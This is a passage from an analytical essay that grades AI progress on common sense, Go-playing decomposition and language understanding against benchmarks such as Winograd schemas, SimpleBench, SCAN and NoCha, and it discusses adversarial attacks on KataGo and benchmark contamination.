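4. They threw out the 500 highest-scoring problems, as long as those scores were at least 0.75, and repeated the process until a round removed fewer than 500.

Such a simple classifier presumably cannot reason about the situation, so if it gets the answer right, the text probably contains a giveaway. In one discarded problem, William climbs beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is weak. A program can match "weak" with "beginner" because both are unflattering, without knowing anything about climbing.

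The filter left 12,282 problems. People got 94% right, while the best models got 79.1% after training on about 41,000 examples, including ones the filter had removed, and 59.4% after training on 800. Part of this shortfall may come from the filter, because it used RoBERTa's embeddings and so would also remove problems that RoBERTa had solved for good reasons.

By 2021 a system had reached 91.3% on WinoGrande. Kocijan and colleagues don't regard this as a sign of common sense, partly because many giveaways had survived the filter. In one remaining problem, a doctor diagnosed Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the system has to work out who had terrible nerves. The filter had also often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. By their count, 56% of the remaining problems had no twin, so they lacked the protection against giveaways that Levesque had designed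 the pairs to provide.

Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the original challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They cite experiments in which models did significantly worse under stricter scoring and different training, and others in which models picked the right noun but not the right explanation. The evidence from stricter scoring is narrower than their conclusion, because it came from systems with further training on such problems and, as they acknowledge, doesn't cover models like GPT-3 that had no such training.

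Translation tests this skill in real use. To translate "The gardener used the shovel more than the rake because it was poorly made" into German, a system has to decide what "it" refers to, because the German words for shovel and rake have different genders. In 2021 researchers found that translation systems handled such sentences badly. These were not the systems that had scored well on the test, so the result shows only that success on the test had not yet carried over to a product that needed the skill.

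On the evidence available in 2022, common sense was met on proxy tests only. That grade rests on a single family of tests, and other tests of common sense could change it. The cause of the improvement is clearer. Most of the rise from GPT-2's 70.7% to GPT-3's 88.3% came from scaling, since the two models used broadly the same method and neither had further training on pronoun problems. A program that reasoned by logic solved 84.2% of a similar set when people prepared the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software prepared the sentences. Finding and encoding the relevant knowledge was the hard part of the logical approach, and pretraining avoided that step.

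### A second example: Go

Levesque started with a listed gap, common sense, and looked for a way to test for it. McCarthy instead started with the weakness of Go programs and inferred that they lacked the ability to split problems into parts. If his inference was sound, a program that played Go superbly should have that ability.

AlphaGo's victory in 2016 met any reasonable threshold for playing Go. Its designers relied mainly on a new training method that combined self-play with reinforcement learning, rather than supplying the missing ability as a separate component. They added search on top. Even without search, KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays about as well as a top-100 European player, which shows how much the training contributes.

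Wang, Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, then tested how far this skill extended. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), they trained an opponent only to exploit KataGo's mistakes. An early version won by getting KataGo to pass too soon under a particular scoring rule. This win had little to do with skill at Go, and a simple restriction on passing stopped it. The next version led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before losing the ring, often until the last move.

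The opponent loses to human amateurs. But a Go expert on the team learned the trick from its games and, without computer help, used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He could win even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would normally guarantee a human professional a win.

This is a problem for anyone who takes Go strength as proof of decomposition. A person can look at a ring of stones as one object and work out whether it is in danger. KataGo may instead recognise patterns that usually go with safety and misread the ring because self-play seldom produces one. Or it may evaluate each group separately but do so badly for rings. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on a ring with its activity on a position that differed by one stone. The clearest differences were in a few channels of one layer, which might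 indicate a local fault rather than a missing ability.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, provide evidence for the less flattering explanation. They put KataGo through nine rounds of training against opponents that used the ring attack. It learned to beat those opponents, but a new one, trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo, still won 81% of games against it at a superhuman setting. The new attacks used rings of slightly different size or shape. People defend against all of these rings equally easily, but KataGo's training on some did not reliably carry over to others. A player with a general method for checking whether a group is safe should not have this problem. Tseng and colleagues also built a program on a different kind of neural network, and ring attacks beat that too. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness.

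This evidence shows that Go programs can beat every human without a dependable way of judging one of the parts of a position, though it doesn't prove that they never split a position up. McCarthy's inference therefore fails, and winning at Go alone justifies a rating of at most "met on proxy tests only" for decomposition. A better test would combine several local fights whose correct outcomes are known, including some in unfamiliar shapes, and check whether the program judges both the individual fights and the whole board correctly.

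### Leaked questions, wrong answers and human exams

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) notes that RedPajama, a large collection of training text, contains 58.2% of the original Winograd sentences. A high score on those sentences could therefore come partly from memory.

But they found that memorization had little effect on WinoGrande scores, and that wording mattered more. When they rewrote the problems so that the blank came at the end of the sentence, all ten models did worse. The largest version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 78% to 70%, and the largest version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 66% to 56%. Some of the drop may be due to a change in scoring, because moving the blank also changed how they calculated the score. For the original sentences, they compared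 the probabilities the model gave to the words after the blank, and for the rewritten ones they compared the probabilities of the candidate answers themselves. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Still, rephrasing a test can change its results even when the test is nearly free of leaks.

Errors in the answer key, by contrast, usually lower scores. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems in which a model has to fix real software and automated tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the automated tests required particular details of the code and so rejected fixes that worked.

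That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. If none of them can be solved fairly, a score much above 84% suggests that the model has seen the answers. The audit covered only problems that o3 tended to fail, so it was unlikely to find cases where the tests accept a wrong fix. OpenAI encouraged researchers to switch to another set, SWE-bench Pro. Then in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimated that about 30% of that set was broken too.

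A test can also measure the wrong thing even when its questions are clean and its answers correct. Brooks made this point about the 1961 calculus program, and about programs that pass a Japanese college entrance exam or an American eighth-grade science test. Anyone who uses a human exam as a proxy therefore has to test separately for the other abilities that a person who passed would have.

### Moving the goalposts

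People who expect rapid progress often complain that when a machine passes the critics' test, the critics say the test never mattered and name a harder one. The Winograd challenge looks like a clear example. Its designers expected any system that solved it to have common sense, but after systems solved it, the designers concluded that it had been a poor test.

But some of the doubts predated the success. In February 2011 Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether passing this test alone would really convince them that a system was intelligent. The following year Charles Ortiz and others proposed that systems should have to explain their answers. Hofstadter didn't change his standard after the success, but the designers did change theirs,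 while admitting that their original claims for the test had turned out false.

A threshold fixed in advance makes such an admission hard to avoid. Suppose a critic had written in 2011 that no system without common sense would score 90% on Winograd schemas. When a system scored 90.1% in 2019, the critic would have had to accept either that it had common sense or that the claim about the test was wrong. The critic could still propose a better test, and might be right that the gap remained, but that would be a new claim with its own date. If the critic denied that the system had common sense, the original claim would still count as a mistake.

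Enthusiasts need the same discipline. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) noted that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure. When models outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, headlines said that machines were better at understanding language, although the benchmark covers only narrow versions of that skill. She also repeated an old complaint about treating every success as a first step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus had compared to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

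Fixing the threshold in advance settles who was right about the test, but the test may still be a poor proxy for the listed gap. The checks on the test therefore also need to be written down beforehand.

Anyone who grades the old lists in 2026 already knows many of the results and can no longer choose a threshold blind. The best substitute is a threshold written down earlier, such as the author's own examples or the human score published with a test. Where neither exists, as with Brooks's goals based on children, the grader has to choose a threshold knowing the results, so the grade deserves less confidence.

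## Judging commonsense knowledge

Marcus's questions about polyester salads and pins in carrots come from the review of commonsense reasoning that he and Davis published in 2015. He returned to them in *Deep learning*, claiming that machines couldn't answer them and that he knew of nobody who had even tried such problems with deep learning. He thought they called for "entirely different sorts of tools" alongside deep learning. He added harder questions, such as how best to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and wrote that no training set would supply the answer.

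### Writing common sense down by hand

The older remedy was to have people type the facts in. Douglas Lenat began the best-known project of this kind, Cyc, in Texas in 1984. Over several decades, his team wrote millions of statements of everyday knowledge in a formal language, for example that a person who dies stays dead. A program drew conclusions from them. Companies and government agencies used Cyc for particular jobs, but it never became able to handle everyday questions in general.

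The polyester salad example suggests why this was so hard. Nobody would think to enter the fact that shirts make bad salads, so the program has to derive it from other facts, such as that people eat salads and can't digest polyester. People have to enter all of those facts and their exceptions, and also translate the question into the formal language. The logic program that attempted Winograd schemas failed at the translation step. It did well when people prepared the sentences by hand and badly when software did.

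### How predicting text could teach the same facts

Writers rarely mention that a pin leaves a hole in a carrot, because readers already know it. A language model might still learn this from text, because even an unstated fact can make text easier to predict.

Suppose a model without the relevant knowledge is predicting the last word of "She pulled the pin out and looked at the hole in the carrot," and gives "carrot" and "pin" a probability of 0.5 each. Its loss on that word is –log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit. A model that gives "carrot" a probability of 0.95 has a loss of about 0.07 bits. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so over billions of sentences it favours whatever improves such predictions, including knowledge of how pins and carrots behave.

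Simpler habits can also produce correct answers. A model could learn that "hole in the" often comes before the name of something soft, and get this sentence right without representing anything about pushing or piercing. It could also learn that people walk to places 50 metres away, which is nearly always a good guess. Training on text rewards a rule of thumb as much as an understanding of the situation when both give the same answer, so a good test needs cases where their answers differ.

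### From sentence completion to trick questions

Within two years of Marcus's remark, researchers were testing neural networks on thousands of such problems. HellaSwag (2019) describes the start of an everyday scene and offers four continuations, three of them machine-written and selected to fool language models. People got over 95% right, and the best models got under 48%. PIQA, from the same year, offers two ways to reach a practical goal, such as cutting a piece of glass. People scored about 95% and models about 77%.

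In 2020, GPT-3 scored 79.3% on HellaSwag and 82.8% on PIQA with a few examples in its prompt, though Brown and colleagues warned that some PIQA questions may have leaked into its training data. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, which matches the human score. GPT-3 had no further training on either test, and these gains came without anyone writing down commonsense facts by hand.

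Davis and Marcus were unimpressed by GPT-3 when they tested it on short stories, publishing the results in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2020. In one story, a thirsty person with a bad cold has accidentally poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw. Davis and Marcus had picked the stories to probe for weaknesses, so the trials don't measure how often GPT-3 failed in general. GPT-3's training had also rewarded likely continuations rather than good advice, and a story in which somebody sniffs a suspicious drink often does end in poisoning, although a person with common sense knows that grape juice is harmless.

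Later test-makers wrote multiple-choice questions around this kind of lapse. SimpleBench covers space and time, social situations and trick questions. One sample question describes someone putting ice cubes into a hot frying pan over several minutes and asks how many whole cubes are left. The arithmetic is a distraction, because the ice melts. The test has 213 questions with six options each, according to *SimpleBench*, a description of it by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average.

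| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Google) | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 83.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | 86.6% |
| Nine people | – | 83.7% |

The first two scores come from older copies of the SimpleBench leaderboard. The third appears in SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, whose title no longer holds for the models in the last row. The scores in that row come second-hand from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). Tabbit, a browser company, copied them from the leaderboard on 8 September and says it could not recheck them.

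The comparison between machines and people here relies on a very small human sample. According to Tabbit, each of the nine people answered 25 questions, which makes 225 answers, or about one per question. Even if those answers were independent, chance alone would leave the human average uncertain by about five percentage points either way, so it could lie between 79% and 89%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are both inside that range. The models have caught up with this group of people, but the sample is too small to show that they have passed them.

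The standard SimpleBench prompt also tells the model that it is an expert at reasoning who always picks "the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint because the test's trap answers are unrealistic. But Tang (2026) wrote 100 questions in 20 categories for *BrainBench* and sent each one to the model with no other instructions. One question is whether someone whose internet is down should google the troubleshooting steps or phone the provider. GPT-4o, from 2024, got 39.7% right, GPT-5.4 got 70.7%, and the best of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3%.

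The models were weakest, at 40% on average, in two categories about physical situations. In one, an object has to travel with its owner, as when a boat needs to reach a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. In the other, the solver has to work out what a person can see from a given position. The models averaged 95% on problems about exponential growth, which are common in textbooks and puzzle books. These averages are rough because each category has only five questions. Tang also reports the number of runs inconsistently, as ten per question in one place and 300 answers per model in another. He had no formal human baseline, but expected adults to find the questions trivial.

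### Walking to the car wash

That expectation turned out to be wrong for at least one question of this type. Early in 2026 people were sharing a question online that asked whether someone who wants to get a car washed should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich tested the question for Opper, a company that sells access to the models and tools for managing what goes into their prompts. On a single attempt, 42 of the 53 models chose walking. When he asked each model ten times, five were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never.

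A survey firm put the same question to 10,000 people, and only 71.5% correctly chose to drive, though they were answering quickly by pressing one of two buttons. A test-maker who assumes that everybody would score 100% will therefore overstate the gap between people and machines. But these human mistakes don't excuse the models that chose walking ten times out of ten, because a person who answers carelessly can usually see the mistake on a second look, whereas those models repeated theirs.

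The explanations are more informative than the scores. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home. Perplexity's Sonar model correctly chose driving on the first attempt, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. On the ten repeats it made the same argument but concluded that one should walk. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right.

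Some later models get it right. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 1 models* records Claude Opus 4.8 choosing to drive because the car has to be at the car wash, though this was a single answer. In an undated poll of 35 models, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 still chose walking and 12 chose driving. By then the question and its answer had spread across the internet, and a model trained afterwards may have seen them, so variants such as Tang's boat are a better check than the original. Any current chatbot can handle the carrot and polyester shirt examples, but these have been in print since 2015, so models may have seen them too.

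*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published in November by researchers at Google, tested more generally whether developers have fixed elementary mistakes like these. It used 544 easy prompts in groups of four close variants. Each group started from a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries that May or June. By the time of the paper, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. The average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

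So the leading models now get most such questions right most of the time, and the remaining problem is mainly that they are unreliable. Visual perception tasks, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so most of the unreliability isn't a problem of common sense. Only 16 of the 544 prompts come under commonsense and physical reasoning.

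### Knowing a fact and using it

A model that recommends walking to the car wash might not have learned that washing a car requires the car, or it might have learned this and failed to use it. Researchers can distinguish these cases by changing the prompt without supplying that fact.

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of six conditions. It was never right when asked plainly. It was right 30% of the time when given background about the user, including the model of the car and where it was parked. It was right 85% of the time when told to set out the situation and the task before choosing an action, with no facts about the car, so it must already have had the knowledge. A follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the benefit shrinks when the same instructions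 are in a longer, more complicated prompt, which is how companies usually deploy them.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence than one question put to one model. It introduces a set of 1,145 requests and tests 12 models on them. Each request depends on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, and includes numbers that suggest a calculation. A model passes if it identifies the problem and doesn't produce a plan that ignores it. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing on 54.8% of the requests. GPT-5.5 passed on 45.5%, and eight models passed on less than 30%. The models did worse on requests that contained more numbers.

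Wu and colleagues say they designed the set to expose weaknesses, and while building it they kept only requests that a strong model had handled wrongly. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often models fail in daily life. The researchers also found that models often mentioned the problem and then went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this on 44% of the requests.

Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about them again in other ways. When they asked about the underlying fact without the task around it, over 90% of the answers were right. They conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the way the task is framed suppresses it. This goes further than their evidence, because they re-asked only about cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem and so had shown the knowledge. In the cases where a model never mentioned it, the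 knowledge might be missing.

They also found that a general instruction to check first whether the task is feasible substantially raised the pass rate for the two models they tried. Since every request in the set contains a trap, the score doesn't measure whether the instruction also makes models object to sensible requests. A model that objected to every request would pass this test without having common sense.

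### McCarthy's barometer

McCarthy's exam question about finding a building's height with a barometer illustrates the same difficulty. The simplest answer on his list is to count the storeys and multiply by ten feet, which doesn't use the barometer. Even the answers that use physics depend on ordinary knowledge. To time the barometer's fall and apply the law of falling bodies, the student first needs to know that buildings have roofs and that a person can stand on one and drop things.

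McCarthy argued that nobody can list beforehand which facts will matter. Adding more facts to Cyc could not solve this, because a program with millions of facts still has to pick out the few that matter. A model trained on an enormous amount of text has the same problem. In Jo's experiment, telling the model where the car was parked helped far less than adding a step that made it consider what the user wanted to achieve. The model struggled to work out what was relevant, which McCarthy thought would be the hard part.

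Giving a model from 2026 the barometer problem would prove little, because the story and its trick answers are famous. The benchmarks above are inconclusive too, because they test a small part of what McCarthy described. Each question has one answer that its author fixed in advance, and usually involves a single hidden fact.

A closer test would start from an unfamiliar practical problem with many workable solutions and then change one detail at a time. If the sky is overcast, measuring shadows no longer works, but dropping the barometer does. If the roof is locked, dropping the barometer no longer works, but measuring shadows does. If the building is painted green, nothing changes. A system with the ability McCarthy wanted would drop the plans that a new detail rules out and keep the rest, without being told that the detail matters. The test should also include irrelevant details, to catch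 a system that changes its answer whenever the prompt changes.

### Grade and route

Common sense is partly met. Models have much of the everyday knowledge that Davis and Marcus asked about, and the best models match a small group of people on trick questions written to fool models. They remain clearly weaker at recognizing without a prompt when this knowledge is relevant, especially when other details in a request suggest a routine answer. This second judgment is less certain than the first because it relies on questions that researchers selected because models failed them, and no one has measured how often the same lapses occur in ordinary use. If people did as badly as models on Wu and colleagues' requests, the grade would have to be higher.

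GPT-3 learned most of its everyday facts in pretraining, by predicting text. It used broadly the same method as GPT-2 at a larger scale, so Marcus was wrong that this part of commonsense knowledge needed entirely different tools.

The reason models have since become better at using that knowledge is harder to identify. Longer reasoning before answering may have helped, but o1-preview already reasoned at length and scored only 41.7% on SimpleBench. In Tang's comparison, extended thinking added about three percentage points to each of two models' scores, and it made GPT-5.4 worse on questions about everyday physics. GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI changed many things between those two models and hasn't published enough for anyone outside the company to tell whether scaling or a new training method caused the gain.

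## Judging language understanding

In his getAbstract interview, Russell asked for machines with "real, rather than superficial, understanding of human language", but he gave no test for telling the two apart. The other lists are more specific. Together they ask for four abilities:

- following grammar, including clauses inside clauses;
- inferring what a text implies without stating it;
- combining known words in new ways;
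- reading a whole book.

Marcus illustrated the first item in *Deep learning* with a sentence about a teenager "who previously crossed the Atlantic" and set a record for flying around the world. A reader has to connect the record with the teenager, although "the Atlantic" is nearer. Marcus doubted that networks could do this reliably if they treated a sentence as a flat sequence of words. To illustrate inference, he compared "John promised Mary to leave" with "John promised to leave Mary". Anyone who confuses them will be wrong about what happens next. The last item comes from Brooks.

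### Distractors and invented commands

In 2017, machines seemed close to human level on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Each question comes with a Wikipedia paragraph, and the system has to pick out the words in the paragraph that answer the question. On F1, which measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one, the best system scored 84.7% and people scored 91.2%.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that the systems were mostly matching keywords. They added a misleading sentence to each paragraph, which they made in four steps:

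1. They altered the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. They chose a fake answer, in this case "Central Park".
3. A program combined the two into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that conflicted with the true answer.

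The average F1 of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%, and people's scores fell from 92.6% to 79.5%. The procedure exaggerated both drops because it tried up to five sentences per question and kept whichever produced the worst answer. With a single random sentence, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost about 29 on average. The systems were relying on shared words far more than people were.

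Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without systematicity*, tested the third ability with SCAN, an artificial language of 13 words whose commands a network has to translate into sequences of actions. In the hardest test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. The network was then tested on commands such as "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% of them right.

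Networks did much better in the same test with "turn left", reaching 90.3%, probably because turning left is also part of other commands, such as "walk left". But they made odd mistakes, such as one network that could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Lake and Baroni also trained a small translation network on 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" and its French equivalent. It then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy".

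Other researchers questioned how much results on SCAN could prove. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that the networks had memorised real biases in the training data, where "jump" never appeared with another word. Lake and Baroni had partly tested this explanation by adding combinations with "jump" to the training data. With eight, the network got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. So it could learn the pattern, but it needed many more examples than a person would. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, in which case solving it would not prove much either.

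### Grammar and composition since then

The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), a broader test from 2018, combined nine tasks, and models overtook the human score within about a year. Its designers had already prepared a harder set, SuperGLUE, on which people averaged 89.8%. Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3% in January 2021. These models had further training on the tasks themselves. Mitchell's complaint that GLUE tests less than its name suggests also applies to SuperGLUE.

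Grammar is easier to isolate. In 2020 Alex Warstadt and colleagues published BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A typical pair might be "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". A model passes if it gives the grammatical version a higher probability. GPT-2 passed about 80% of the time, and people picked the right sentence about 89% of the time. Chatbots have since written vast amounts of complicated English with few grammatical mistakes, which is better evidence of grammatical ability than the benchmark.

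Composition took longer. Convolutional networks, best known for recognising images, did better on SCAN than the networks Lake and Baroni had used. But *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that their errors were unsystematic, so they hadn't fully learned any of the rules. A purpose-built design in the 2019 paper on separating syntax and semantics improved scores substantially.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept an ordinary network but changed its training, giving it a stream of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing. Memorising meanings was useless, so the network had to work them out from a few examples and combine them. On a test with invented words, it did about as well as people, with roughly four correct answers in five, and made similar mistakes. It still failed when SCAN required longer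 sequences than those in training. Lake and Baroni had suggested this kind of training in 2017, in the paper that identified the gap.

Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had already found another way in 2022. They wrote a prompt with 14 examples of how to break a command into smaller ones and solve those in order. With this prompt, a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code got at least 99% of SCAN right, including the longer sequences, compared with 16% when the examples showed step-by-step reasoning without this breakdown. SCAN had been online for years, so some of it may have been in the training data. But both scores came from the same model, so the gain was due to the strategy the researchers supplied, not to memorization.

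### Reading a whole book

A long novel tests several of these abilities at once. For a test called NoCha, described in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) paid readers of recent novels to write pairs of claims, one true and one false. In the published example, the true claim is that a character cannot work out what kind of portal a key opens, and the false one is that she can. She cannot because the object is really a cure for poisoning. Searching the novel for the word "portal" wouldn't be enough to determine which claim is true.

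The model receives the entire book, about 98,500 words on average, and judges each claim separately. It gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o did best, at 55.8%. A second group of readers agreed with the labels on 97.4% of individual claims, or about 95% of pairs if their errors were independent.

Karpinska and colleagues also gave GPT-4o up to 50 excerpts chosen by a search program instead of the whole book. On the pairs that all the main models had attempted, it scored 51.0% with the excerpts and 58.2% with the book, so the rest of the novel added only about seven points. The models' average accuracy was 59.8% on pairs that depended on a sentence or two and 41.6% on pairs that required reasoning about the whole book. Models could already find a planted sentence in a text of this length almost perfectly, so finding the relevant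 passage was not their only problem.

*PRELUDE* (2025) reports that by August 2025 models had "largely conquered" the public portion of NoCha, which consists of classic novels. These novels and a great deal of commentary on them were probably in the training data, so the result doesn't establish how well models read new books. PRELUDE tests whether models can tell if an invented backstory for a character is consistent with the original book. Models trailed people by over 15% on the answers, and by over 30% when their reasoning also had to be correct. They struggled even with books as old as NoCha's classics, so familiarity with a book was not enough to do well. *NovelHopQA* (2025), which uses 4,000 questions that require several connected facts from a novel, concludes that letting models take in more text is necessary but not sufficient.

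Newer evidence favours models on one part of the skill, keeping track of people and things as a story unfolds. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found that large enough models did this more accurately than people, and that the ability appeared in models with under a billion parameters. People often read with shallow strategies that are good enough for the purpose, so comparing the models with an ideal reader would have made the models look worse than they are. However, tracking people and things doesn't require working out what a whole novel implies.

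### The octopus argument

Some critics think that no score on such tests could establish understanding. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They distinguished form, such as letters or sounds, from meaning, which they defined as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. To understand an expression is to recover that intention, which usually concerns something outside language. Their thought experiment runs as follows:

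1. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable.
2. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is superb at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies.
3. It cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because A and B have exchanged plenty of it.
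4. A invents a coconut catapult and asks B to build one and report back. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. It may get away with "Cool idea, great job!", but only because A reads a meaning into the words.
5. A bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help.

Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between form and communicative intent, because its training data contains only the form.

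One reply is that the octopus has had too little text to learn from. It has only overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model has been trained on survival guides and engineering manuals. Bender and Koller expected that any finite amount of text would leave a system unprepared for some new situations, and when they gave GPT-2 the bear message, its answers were useless. Chatbots now respond to such a message with sensible advice. That counts against step 5 as a prediction of what machines won't be able to do, although much has been written about bears and catapults.

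Another reply is that text contains more than form. Computer code often includes checks that connect it with what it does, such as a line asserting that a function returns 5 when given 2 and 3. Bender and Koller accepted that such checks could provide some grounding. William Merrill and colleagues (2021) then proved that enough assertions allow a learner to reproduce the meanings in a language if each expression always has the same value, as in some artificial languages. When values depend on context, as they do in English, the task can be impossible for any algorithm, so whether the reply holds for English is unsettled.

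A deeper disagreement is about what meaning is. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argued that much of it lies in how concepts relate to one another rather than in links to objects. For example, people understand the word "unicorn" even though there are no unicorns to link it to. If they are right, a model could learn a large share of meaning from text, because text is full of such relations.

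*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 active authors in language processing a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Respondents were evenly divided on whether some model trained only on text could ever understand language in a non-trivial sense, with 51% agreeing. For models that also had images or sensor data, 67% agreed. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding.

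Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined, so two respondents could expect the same behaviour from machines and still answer differently. The 51% may also be too high for the field as a whole, because Americans were heavily overrepresented in the sample and 61% of respondents in the United States agreed, compared with 31% in Europe.

### Two definitions, two grades

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguished formal from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge, a grasp of the situation and social skill. They noted that some people with severe brain damage lose most of their language but can still do arithmetic or play chess. They judged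 language models strong in formal competence and uneven in functional competence.

The distinction exposes some double counting on the lists. If a machine misreads a story because it lacks common sense, a critic could record that failure under both common sense and language. Much of what Russell called real understanding is functional, so it partly repeats other items.

Judged by performance, the four abilities come out differently:

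| Ability | Grade | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Met | Mostly scaled-up pretraining |
| Inference from short texts | Met on proxy tests only | Pretraining, often with further training on the task |
| Combining known parts in new ways | Met on proxy tests only | A new training method, or a large model with a strategy supplied in the prompt |
| Reading a whole book | Partly met | Longer inputs, with other causes unclear |

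Overall, language understanding is partly met. The grade for books is the least certain, because the PRELUDE comparison is from August 2025 and models have improved a lot since. A current test on newly published novels could raise that grade.

The item is still open if judged by grounding. A model trained only on text fails Bender and Koller's definition however well it scores. But leading chatbots also learn from images, so the octopus argument doesn't directly apply to them, and there is no agreed test of whether images supply enough of what text lacks. The first grade is more useful for forecasting what machines will be able to do. The grounding grade would help with that if a lack of grounding predicted particular failures, but the clearest failure Bender and Koller predicted has not held up.

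The claim that new ideas are needed has a mixed record too. In the 2022 survey, half the respondents thought explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important application, and only 17% thought scaling existing techniques could solve practically any important problem. Chatbots reached their present command of grammar without built-in linguistic structure. The critics have a stronger case on composition, since Lake and Baroni's network needed a different kind of training.

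### A prerequisite or a means?

Russell expected language to be a bottleneck for other abilities. He wrote in *Human Compatible* that a machine needs knowledge to read, but most knowledge comes from reading. He feared that misreadings would produce false beliefs, which would cause more misreadings, instead of the machine working up from easy texts to harder ones. His example was NELL, a Carnegie Mellon University program that had collected over 120 million beliefs from the web by 2018, with high confidence assigned to only 3% of them.

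Pretraining largely avoids this spiral. NELL used its earlier conclusions to interpret new text, so its mistakes could accumulate. Pretraining corrects every guess against the word a person wrote, so a mistaken guess doesn't become evidence for the next one. A language model can therefore learn grammar and facts together, without mastering either first.

Language then helped with other items on the lists, including everyday knowledge, learning new tasks from a prompt, and composition. In Zhou's experiment on composition, the model solved long commands by writing out shorter ones and reusing the answers.

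## Judging causal reasoning

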